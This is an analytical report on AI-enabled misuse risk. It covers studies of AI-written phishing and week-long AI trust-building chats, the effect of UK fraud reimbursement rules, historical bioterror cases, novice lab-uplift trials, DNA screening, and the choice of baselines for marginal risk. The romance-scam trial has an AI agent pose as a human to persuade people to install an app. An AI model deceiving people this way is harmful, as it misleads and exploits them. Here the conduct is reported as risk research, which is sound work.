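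Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much AI helped or whether younger people would have done better. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

A click doesn't necessarily lead to a loss, either. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently come close to losing money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. A test that stopped at the click would have counted the scam as a successful attack, even though the bank prevented the loss after he had been fooled.

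Training, at least in its usual form, does little to improve people's judgment. Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran an eight-month experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a health system at the University of California San Diego, described in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. They randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to none, then sent them ten different simulated phishing messages. Employees who clicked saw training material, or an error page if they were in the control group.

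Training reduced the failure rate by only about 2 percentage points. The choice of message mattered far more, since some messages deceived 1% to 2% of employees and others deceived over 30%. More than half of the employees clicked on at least one message during the study. One reason training helped so little is that over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. In a smaller hospital study, Yeng et al. (2026) prepared staff before the simulated attack and found no statistically significant reduction in clicks.

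The value of cutting the click rate by 2 percentage points depends on what the attacker wants. If a message deceives 10% of 19,500 employees, 1,950 people click, and training might cut this to 1,560. That would reduce the income of a fraudster who steals a little from each victim by a fifth, but it would hardly hinder an intruder who needs only one password.

Long conversations may be more dangerous than single emails. Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to chat by text with two strangers for a week. One was a person and the other an AI agent, but the volunteers thought both were human. Both tried to build trust through friendly, platonic conversation, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed it when the AI asked and 18% when the human asked. They also rated the AI as more trustworthy.

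That is a difference of about six people, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners had six hours of training, so real scammers with months of practice would probably have done better. People also agree to install a free app much more readily than to send their savings. The trial is decent evidence that AI can hold this kind of conversation as well as an inexperienced person, but we can infer little from it about how much money AI could take.

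Content filters don't seem to help much with romance-scam conversations. Gressel and colleagues ran such dialogues through three widely used filters, which flagged none of them, probably because each message looked like ordinary friendly talk. Filters can do better with other material. A large online platform detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements when British banks shared intelligence with it.

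### Why an implausible message can pay

In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley argues that implausible emails can be profitable because they put off people who would reply but never send money. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes work, so a scammer loses money on anyone who chats for a week and then becomes suspicious.

Here is an invented example, in which a scammer sends each of two messages to the same number of people:

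| | Plausible message | Implausible message |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 500 |
| People who eventually pay $1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Profit if each reply takes $20 of work | −$100,000 | $40,000 |
| Profit if each reply takes $0.20 of work | $98,000 | $49,900 |

When scammers must put a lot of labor into each conversation, only the implausible message makes money. If AI greatly reduces that labor, the plausible message becomes more profitable and the number of victims doubles. Herley's argument explains why crude messages were rational when people had to answer every reply, and it suggests that such messages will become less common.

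In the gangs that Gressel and colleagues studied, human workers do some of the same filtering. They drop people who have little money or remain doubtful, so that they can spend their time on better prospects. If time becomes less scarce, the gangs may drop fewer people.

Herley also found that making potential victims ten times rarer can cut the number that scammers find by a factor of a thousand, because most of those who remain are no longer worth looking for. Protecting most people can therefore protect some of the others too. Cheaper attacks have the opposite effect, because they make more potential victims worth looking for.

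### What happened when payment systems changed

Banks record losses before and after they introduce a new defense, so payment systems provide evidence that is rare in computer security. For example, a criminal who copies a card's magnetic stripe can do little with the copy where shops and cash machines require the card's chip. Losses from counterfeit British cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and UK Finance credits the spread of chips around the world. Criminals now use the copies mostly in countries that haven't upgraded to chips.

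Cases of remote purchase fraud, in which criminals buy things with stolen card details, more than doubled over the same period, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. Losses fell slightly, from £432 million to £424 million, so counting only successful frauds would have greatly overstated the change in harm. UK Finance attributes the smaller average loss to extra checks such as one-time passcodes.

Many British banks also check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. This can reveal that money meant for a solicitor is about to go to a stranger, but not that an investment company is fake. In that case the names match, because the customer entered the fake company's name and the account belongs to that company.

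Losses have changed as one would expect from these checks. Losses to scams that redirect a payment fell from at least £210 million in 2020, more than half of the £421 million lost to authorized fraud that year, to £139 million in 2025. Losses to dishonest payees, such as fake investment firms, more than doubled to £437 million. But there was no comparison group of banks without the checks, and banks introduced other warnings over the same years. Some criminals may also have switched to scams that a name check can't catch, so the checks may have changed the type of fraud more than the total.

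Britain's reimbursement rule has been evaluated more carefully. Since October 2024, banks and payment firms have had to repay most victims of authorized fraud within Britain, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Britain is the only country with such a rule, according to Seers, a Reuters journalist.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The consultants found that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million that customers transferred. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration.

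The largest improvements came from the firms with the weakest records. Before the rule, some firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as others, relative to their total payments. Receiving firms had little financial reason to care until the rule made them pay half. The five worst then cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23%, if at all. Chance is unlikely to explain reductions this large, although firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve a bit anyway.

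Nothing suggests that scammers became less persuasive or that customers became harder to deceive. Frontier Economics also found no evidence that people took less care because they expected to get their money back, an effect some economists would predict. Only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule. The most likely explanation is that firms watched payments more closely, held suspicious ones and shut down accounts that received stolen money. If so, the same attacks did less harm because the payment system had better defenses.

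The size of the effect is disputed. The rule applied to every firm at once, so the consultants had no control group. They also counted only scams that victims reported within six months, to make the periods comparable. UK Finance (2026) objected that this misses many investment and romance scams, which can go undetected for years. Its own figures count losses when a bank closes the case, and on that basis authorized fraud rose by 19% in 2025. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a further 22% rise in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier.

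Both sets of figures can be right. By one estimate, victims take up to 18 months on average to report an investment scam, so many of the cases that banks closed in early 2026 may date from around the time the rule began. The evaluation is good evidence about scams that victims discover quickly, but it can't yet show whether the rule reduced the investment scams that account for the largest losses.

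Some fraud also seems to have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as those sent abroad. Losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Which?, a consumer group, pointed to sharp increases in both international transfers and transfers within a single bank, which the rule also excludes. If all of the £39 million increase in international losses came from criminals avoiding the rule, it would offset more than half of the £73 million saving. The PSR plans a formal consultation on the rules in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

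### Whether moving money is the real limit

AI's persuasiveness may hardly matter if scammers already find more willing victims than they can collect from. Herley's earlier work found that a shortage of accomplices limited theft from bank accounts. Authorized fraud, in which the victim sends the money willingly, has a similar bottleneck because a "money mule" must still receive the money and pass it on before the bank notices. Information-sharing among British banks helped disrupt 12,438 money mules in 2025.

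The British data provide some support for this view. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, recorded 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine financial institutions. Nationally, cases of authorized fraud rose by only 7%. If the two figures are comparable, the share of attempts that succeeded fell by about a third. BioCatch also recorded a 16% increase in mule activity, close to the 19% increase in losses. This could be because the supply of mules limited how much scammers stole, or because scammers needed more mules as they stole more.

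The way gangs use their workers suggests that the need to persuade victims also limits fraud. Gressel and colleagues mapped one operation in Myanmar with about 300 people, 87% of whom found victims and talked to them. A gang that already had more victims than it could collect from would have little reason to house, guard and feed so many people to find more.

Still, replacing those workers with AI wouldn't multiply the gang's income without limit, because the number of senior specialists would eventually cap the number of victims. These specialists take over when it is time to get the money, and everybody interviewed said that gangs don't trust ordinary workers with this stage. Insiders also said that AI still cost more than forced labor, although AI has become much cheaper since those interviews.

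The limit on moving money is itself a defense, strongest where receiving banks have to pay for fraud and much weaker for cryptocurrency, which many investment scams use. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. A more persuasive AI could therefore add little harm where banks block most suspicious payments, but a great deal where victims can send their savings straight to an exchange.

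### Small losses and frameworks built for catastrophes

Developers designed their safety frameworks mainly for catastrophes such as pandemics, but scams that cost each victim £670 could add up to an enormous loss. Nasdaq Verafin, which sells anti-fraud software, estimates that consumers worldwide lost £430 billion to fraud in 2025. If AI increased that by 1%, the additional loss would be £4.3 billion a year. That is more than four times the expected annual cost of a £10 billion disaster with a one-in-ten chance of happening each year.

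There are good reasons not to treat fraud and catastrophe as equivalent. Fraud builds up gradually, so banks and governments can see it and respond, as Britain did. A catastrophe may leave no time to respond and nobody to reimburse the victims. Theft also transfers money to criminals instead of destroying it, so the loss to society differs from the loss to the victims. But the stolen money funds organized crime, reimbursement doesn't undo the distress, and a retired couple who lose their savings suffer a large loss.

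A threshold based on total fraud would also cover far too many technologies. About 66% of authorized fraud cases in Britain start online and another 17% start by phone or text message, but nobody would ban the telephone for that reason. The relevant number is the uplift from a particular model, which may be slight because scammers can keep using older models. The AI in the week-long trial relied mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models surpassed long ago.

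Delaying a model's release is therefore a poor remedy for most fraud, though it may be sensible for a model that could help cause a pandemic. Developers can do more about scams by watching for accounts that run many similar conversations, closing them and sharing what they learn with banks. An assessment of misuse risk should count many small losses, since leaving them out would treat £4.3 billion a year as zero. But they need their own threshold, set in additional losses per year, and safeguards suited to a harm that people can measure and reduce after release.

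## Biological attack and defenses that whole populations share

The harm from a biological attack depends heavily on what a society has prepared in advance, because nobody can reverse a fatal infection the way a bank can return money after failing to stop a suspicious payment.

A population's defenses depend on how many people are already immune, how quickly doctors and laboratories notice an unusual illness, how many patients hospitals can treat, and whether vaccines and medicines can reach people in time. They also include controls on materials, the best known of which is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Companies make this DNA to customers' specifications, and biologists use it in ordinary research. A company that screens its orders checks who the customer is and whether the requested DNA resembles that of something dangerous.

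*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, groups such defenses into prevention, detection, attribution, readiness and response, and resilience. Attribution, or working out who was responsible, may deter some attackers. The most important distinction for estimating risk is whether a defense stops someone from preparing an attack or limits the harm afterward. Controls on materials mainly reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, while surveillance, hospitals and medicines mainly reduce the loss.

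Suppose an AI model raises the yearly chance of a particular biological attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 in each of two countries. In the first, good disease surveillance and a ready supply of medicine would hold deaths to 500, so the model adds an average of half a death a year. In the second, which lacks those defenses, the same attack would kill 50,000 people, so the model adds an average of 50 deaths a year. A test of the model alone would show the same uplift for both countries.

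### Two attacks and a failed program

In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon infected restaurant customers with salmonella, hoping to win a county election by making other voters too sick to vote. In a town of about 10,000 people, 751 fell ill and at least 45 went to the hospital, but nobody died. Health officials noticed the outbreak quickly but at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned it was an attack about a year later, after the commune's leader publicly accused some of his followers.

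This case supports the claim that crude attacks can harm an unprepared public. The attackers needed no advanced science, and their victims had no reason to be suspicious. But the harm was far below the level developers have in mind when they set thresholds for biological weapons, partly because victims could get ordinary medical care.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans and made 17 others ill. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, and antibiotics can prevent the disease if people take them early enough. Health officials advised about 10,000 people who might have been exposed to take antibiotics for 60 days. Cleaning the contaminated buildings cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The FBI concluded that the attacker was a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. A later review by the National Academies found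 that the scientific evidence alone was not conclusive.

If the FBI was right, this attacker already had the training and the access, so the government would have learned little about the threat from a study of how much AI helps novices. The letters also caused disruption on a far larger scale than the deaths, so a risk estimate based only on deaths would leave out most of the harm.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had money, scientifically trained members and several years to work on biological weapons. It wanted mass casualties, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths. Outsiders did not recognize them as biological attacks until police investigated the cult in 1995. By then it had turned to chemical weapons, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway that year killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

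The public had no special protection against Aum's biological program, which failed because the cult could not carry out its plans. The difficulty of carrying out an attack can therefore protect even a weakly defended target. It protects neglected computer systems much less often; the FortiGate attacker got into hundreds of networks with limited skill. AI might also make attacks easier to carry out. Aum's later attack shows that a group that still means to kill people can remain dangerous after one program fails.

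Three cases are too few to show how often such attempts succeed. The record is also incomplete, since the Oregon poisonings might have been classified as a natural outbreak if the commune had stayed united.

A profitable cyberattack can pay for more attempts, but none of these three biological attackers was trying to make money from the victims. Making such attacks easier may mean that more people could carry one out, without creating a large group who want to. But one attacker could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the small number of likely attackers is less reassuring than it would be for fraud.

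### How contagion changes the argument

Losses from fraud grow mostly in proportion to the number of victims. If a scam takes $670 from each victim, twice as many victims lose about twice as much. Harm from some diseases, including anthrax, also grows in proportion to the number of people exposed, but people with a contagious disease can infect others who were not exposed to the original attack.

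Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, for the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If R stays below 1, the outbreak dies out, and the expected number of infections for each initial case is:

> Total infections = 1 + R + R² + R³ + ... = 1 / (1 − R)

At an R of 0.5, each initial case leads to an average of two infections, including the first. At 0.8 it leads to five, and at 0.9 to ten. A defense that reduces R from 0.9 to 0.8 would halve the total. Immunity and isolating patients can both reduce R, and early detection helps because it lets people act sooner.

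If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity, changes in behavior or public health measures bring R down. At an R of 2, one case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. An outbreak that starts with two cases is, on average, only one round ahead of an outbreak that starts with one.

So repetition affects the size of the harm less than it does in fraud, but it still raises the probability that any harm happens. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. An AI model that led many more people to try could be extremely dangerous even if it didn't improve each person's chances.

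Contagion also makes countries depend on each other. If one country misses the first cases, the outbreak has time to spread abroad. This situation resembles Varian's weakest-link case. Strong hospitals elsewhere would still save lives, but they might have to treat far more patients than if the first country had detected the outbreak earlier.

A hardened target is difficult to define for a biological attack. In cybersecurity, one company can install a fix that another lacks, but no population has immunity to a disease that nobody has encountered before. The gap between realistic and hardened targets is therefore narrower in biology, at least at the start of an outbreak.

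The gap in harm between populations widens once governments respond. During the first two years of COVID-19, Peru had one of the highest death rates in the world, while New Zealand, a remote island country that closed its borders, recorded fewer deaths than would be expected in normal times. Neither population had prior immunity to the new virus. Even well-prepared countries had to wait a long time for some defenses. The first thoroughly tested vaccine was authorized about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast for a vaccine.

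The cyber argument therefore applies only partly to biological attacks. Defenses still affect how much harm an attack does, and crude attacks can hurt people who have no protection. But the claim that most of the harm comes from many small successes fits contagious disease poorly, because a single success could do more harm than all the others combined. Evaluators of biological risk have less reason to ask which country an attacker would choose and more reason to ask how well the whole world would cope.

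### What the trials of novices measured

Most direct evidence about AI and biological misuse concerns people with little training. Developers care about this group because it far outnumbers experts, and because a model that replaced expertise would remove one of the main barriers to an attack.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, contains the strongest published result for novices on written tasks. Non-experts wrote laboratory plans for recovering a virus, some with leading AI models and others with only the internet. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

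Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean that people with AI were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet group had written feasible plans, the same odds ratio would imply that about 34% of the AI group had, and if 30% had, about 67%. The effect is large in either case. The institute also checked a selection of the AI-written plans in a laboratory, which makes its scoring more credible than expert opinion alone.

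In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modeled the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The participants received safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks, and the AI models did not have their usual safety filters.

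| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the task of keeping cells alive and growing | 68.8% | 55.3% |

These percentages represent four people with AI and five without who completed the core tasks. That difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in growing cells, though it came close. People with AI did tend to get further, and a higher share of them completed the step in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit.

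So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

The trial's result also surprised forecasters and experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast was that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, against 12% of those without it. Both figures were too high, and the expected benefit did not appear. Estimates of cyber risk rely on similar expert judgments, often without a trial to check them against.

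The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by doing a job. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notes and conversations and found that the models also contributed to the poor results. In one task, only 29 of the 77 people with AI began the hands-on work with choices that could have succeeded. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the manual work itself may have been as high as 41%.

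Those 29 people may have been unusually capable, so others might have done worse even with correct advice. Still, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written questions better, so the trial's result is now weak evidence about current models. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' inexperience as a defense.

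The UK AI Security Institute reported more worrying laboratory results. In its internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute gave no success rates or comparison group for these studies, and people who ask more questions may simply be more determined. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in the one task with enough successes to test for it.

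The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI company Reflection published in November 2026 while preparing to release Beam, describes a newer trial. It compared how much Beam and Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, could help a novice. Kimi K3 is a suitable baseline for deciding whether to release Beam. But the trial was small, its results were not statistically significant, and it covered only written plans for a single pathogen. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

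None of these trials measured a population's defenses. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and left out the work of acquiring materials, so their trial didn't test whether suppliers would turn anyone away. Reflection's participants never entered a laboratory. Even if a participant had completed every task, that wouldn't show how soon a doctor would notice an outbreak or whether a hospital would have enough beds. Researchers can multiply an existing estimate of risk by an uplift of 1.4, but they have to produce that estimate separately.

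Researchers and developers recognize that biosecurity tests fall short of estimating actual risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes a review of how far short they fall. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, advised in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that judgments of feasibility should account for protections throughout the supply chain, many of them unrelated to AI.

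*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares an attacker's progress to climbing a ladder toward a gate. A trained scientist with a laboratory starts much higher than a novice, so the same help from AI could matter more to the scientist, and trials of novices can't measure that effect.

### Screening and preparedness in late 2026

On November 5, 2026, the United States replaced its earlier framework for DNA screening with a stricter policy. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. The rules also cover machines that make DNA in a buyer's own laboratory.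 Violators can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems instead of accepting suppliers' assurances. These tests could measure whether one of the defenses works, which AI trials do not do. But NIST's duties depend on its funding, and the policy does not take full effect until October 2027.

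The policy also doesn't bind buyers without federal funding. NTI wants Congress to extend the requirements to the whole market, and bipartisan bills in both chambers would move toward that. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers and scientists in signing a June letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

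Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on rules. Hopkins (2026) examines their efforts in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* and suggests that American requirements could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. That would help with the weakest-link problem without a treaty, though the effect depends on how much those suppliers value the American market.

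*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants public information to leave attackers unsure which providers are weak. This last goal complicates the idea that evaluators should publish the strength of a target's defenses, because a list of the worst performers could help an attacker, even though an overall figure can inform a risk estimate.

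Screening can only reduce the chance that someone prepares an attack. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, called it one tool among many and urged more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Those measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so their value doesn't depend on estimates of how dangerous AI is.

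The state of these broader defenses is harder to judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system is structurally unable to detect and respond to certain kinds of threat. In October, Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on earlier detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, with much of the companies' share in credits for using their models. It will take time to learn whether this funding shortens the response to an outbreak.

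Safeguards on AI models can provide some of that time. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it in practice. In 2025, it estimated that the best openly available models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If dangerous biological abilities spread at that pace, an ability that appeared in a closed model when the American policy came out could be openly available before the policy takes full effect 11 months later.

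## The case for testing against hardened targets

A company that hasn't updated its server in five years may have no defense against free hacking software. If an AI model can also break into that server, the company is in hardly any more danger. But a model that gets into a network nobody could breach last year clearly adds to the danger. Some evaluators therefore prefer targets that existing tools can't defeat, because every success against them shows that the model can do something those tools can't.

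### What a model adds to existing tools

This argument concerns marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk at a chosen baseline. The U.S. AI Safety Institute limited its draft guidelines to marginal risk and advised developers to account for the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. It noted that these tools may serve some attackers better than a new model would.

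OpenAI applies a similar test when it decides which dangers to track. One of the five criteria in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is that the harmful outcome must be "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, without advanced AI. The criterion may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

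The argument is sound but incomplete, because a model can greatly increase harm without adding a new ability. Under OpenAI's wording, an outcome can be net new "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". If one amateur breached a thousand firms in a week, that would be new even if every breach used an old technique.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute gave an example in which a model only saves an attacker time. If the model automates a task that takes up 20% of each operation, the attacker can make 25% more attempts, because each one takes 80% as long. The institute cautioned that harm might not rise by exactly 25%, partly because faster attacks may attract more attackers. It also suggested looking for targets that aren't worth an expert's time but would be worth attacking if AI did the work. A test on hardened targets alone would miss most of these effects.

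Murray and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. They divided the change in expected harm among the four factors in their risk calculation, attributing more of it to the factors that AI multiplied by more. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the chance of success, harm would rise eightfold, and they would attribute two-thirds of the increase to the chance of success. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any of the nine scenarios. The reasons included a greater risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

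That should make us somewhat less worried about models that only speed up existing criminals. But most of the estimates came from a language model, which gave more conservative quantities than the human experts did. Since then, the hacker who attacked shopping websites has targeted more than 1,200 of them at a cost of about $4 each, so those limits may be weaker than the estimates implied.

Testers can also measure marginal risk on a weak target if they try the older tools on it too. Suppose an expert with ordinary software needs a day to break in, while a novice with the new model needs ten minutes. Both succeed, so testers would have to record time, cost and skill as well as success to see the large uplift. The counterfactual argument is therefore a much stronger reason to include a comparison than to harden the target.

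### Which baseline to compare with

Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. But the estimate depends on the baseline, as *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains. A developer might compare a new model with human performance, the technology of some earlier year, its own previous model or a competitor's model.

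*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reduces the choice of baseline to either a world without modern AI or one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reports that developers do not consistently specify which they use.

Here is an invented example of why the choice matters. Suppose criminals cause $100 million of harm a year to small firms before they have AI, and five models then come out in turn, each raising the harm by 20% over the previous level:

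| | Harm per year | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 million | | |
| First model | $120 million | 20% | 20% |
| Second model | $144 million | 20% | 44% |
| Third model | $173 million | 20% | 73% |
| Fourth model | $207 million | 20% | 107% |
| Fifth model | $249 million | 20% | 149% |

If every developer accepted increases of up to 25% over the previous level, they would release all five models, and the harm would more than double. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts it with the practice in most mature safety-critical industries, where companies compare risk with a stable baseline and check whether it meets set criteria.

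Percentages can also mislead when the baselines differ. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a small percentage increase in fraud could cost more than a doubling of some rare crime.

The most contentious baseline is a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to this baseline, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must also publicly announce the change, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than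 the other developer.

A developer might relax its safeguards on the grounds that strict ones achieve little if criminals can just use another model. Williams and colleagues point out that this leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The last condition is unlikely to hold, because two models may have different strengths. The developer also has to judge the other model's abilities and safeguards from outside, and even judging its own can be hard.

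If every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that because there are only about three to ten leading developers, one developer's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total is far too high, even a tenth of it may be unacceptable.

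A fixed baseline has problems too. Nobody can observe what criminals in 2026 would have done with only the tools of 2021, so the comparison becomes more speculative every year. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a fixed standard could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Developers should probably report both comparisons. The increase since before modern AI indicates how serious the problem has become, and the increase over the best available model indicates how much withholding the new model would help. The choice of baseline matters most for weakly defended targets, where harm tends to build up in small steps. The first breach of a system that nobody could breach before would stand out against either baseline.

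### The worst outcomes

The possibility of rare, extreme harm is a stronger reason to use hardened targets. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A thousand breaches of dental practices at $100,000 each would cost $100 million, far below the economic threshold. To reach it, an attacker might have to disable a power grid or a major payment system, whose owners have strong reasons to defend it.

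For rare events of this kind, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood that the model causes. If a model raises the yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected additional loss is $200 million a year. That is more than twice the $90 million in losses that the invented Model B caused through 900 crude breaches. If the increase is only a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected additional loss is $20 million a year, which is less than the crude breaches caused.

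Nobody can measure such small changes in probability, so the calculation can't show which model is more dangerous. This uncertainty favors testing against hardened targets, because testers can at least find out whether a model has the ability a disaster would require.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the company's highest threshold for cyber capability. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Testers who used only weak targets couldn't have learned that it could do this to well-defended systems.

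Critical organizations are not always well defended. The WannaCry worm disrupted Britain's National Health Service through a flaw that already had a fix. In 2024, criminals disrupted pharmacies and medical payments across the United States by attacking Change Healthcare, a claims processor. The chief executive of its parent company told Congress that the attackers had used stolen credentials to log in through a portal that lacked multi-factor authentication.

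The U.S. AI Safety Institute also noted that owners are often slow to install fixes and that many old systems can no longer receive them. Replacing such a system may be expensive or disruptive, so an important one could stay exposed for years after its owner learns of the danger.

The two healthcare cases show that a model could cause very serious harm without being able to breach a hardened network. An attacker might find a neglected entry point into an important organization or, as with a worm, hit many ordinary organizations at once. Two cases are too few to show how common such weaknesses are among critical services.

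The risk of rare but catastrophic harm is probably the best argument for testing against hardened targets, and no number of tests on weak targets can replace those tests. Strictly, though, it supports testing models against critical systems as they are, including those with missing updates and forgotten portals, because testers who assume that every important system is hardened could miss the easiest route to a disaster.

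### Room to tell strong models apart

A test has headroom if models can still improve their scores on it, and it can lose that headroom quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of capture-the-flag puzzles in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*.

AISI reached a similar conclusion about networks after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. It expected undefended test networks to soon become so easy that they would no longer separate the strongest models or reveal trends, so it planned tests with monitoring, security software and defenders who respond during an attack.

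*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) makes a related argument about biological weapons. If an AI model passes a difficult biology exam, skeptics can reply that it is only repeating facts anyone could look up. If it then passes a test of solving laboratory problems, they can reply that a novice wouldn't know what to ask. Even if it helps novices in a real laboratory, they can object that making a weapon would be harder.

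A model's failure on a test is fairly reassuring, but a pass doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, so developers move on to a slightly harder test each time. Righetti worried that models would eventually pass every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive safeguards. Righetti's solution was to start with a test whose results would convince people and work backward from it, agreeing in advance which results would justify action.

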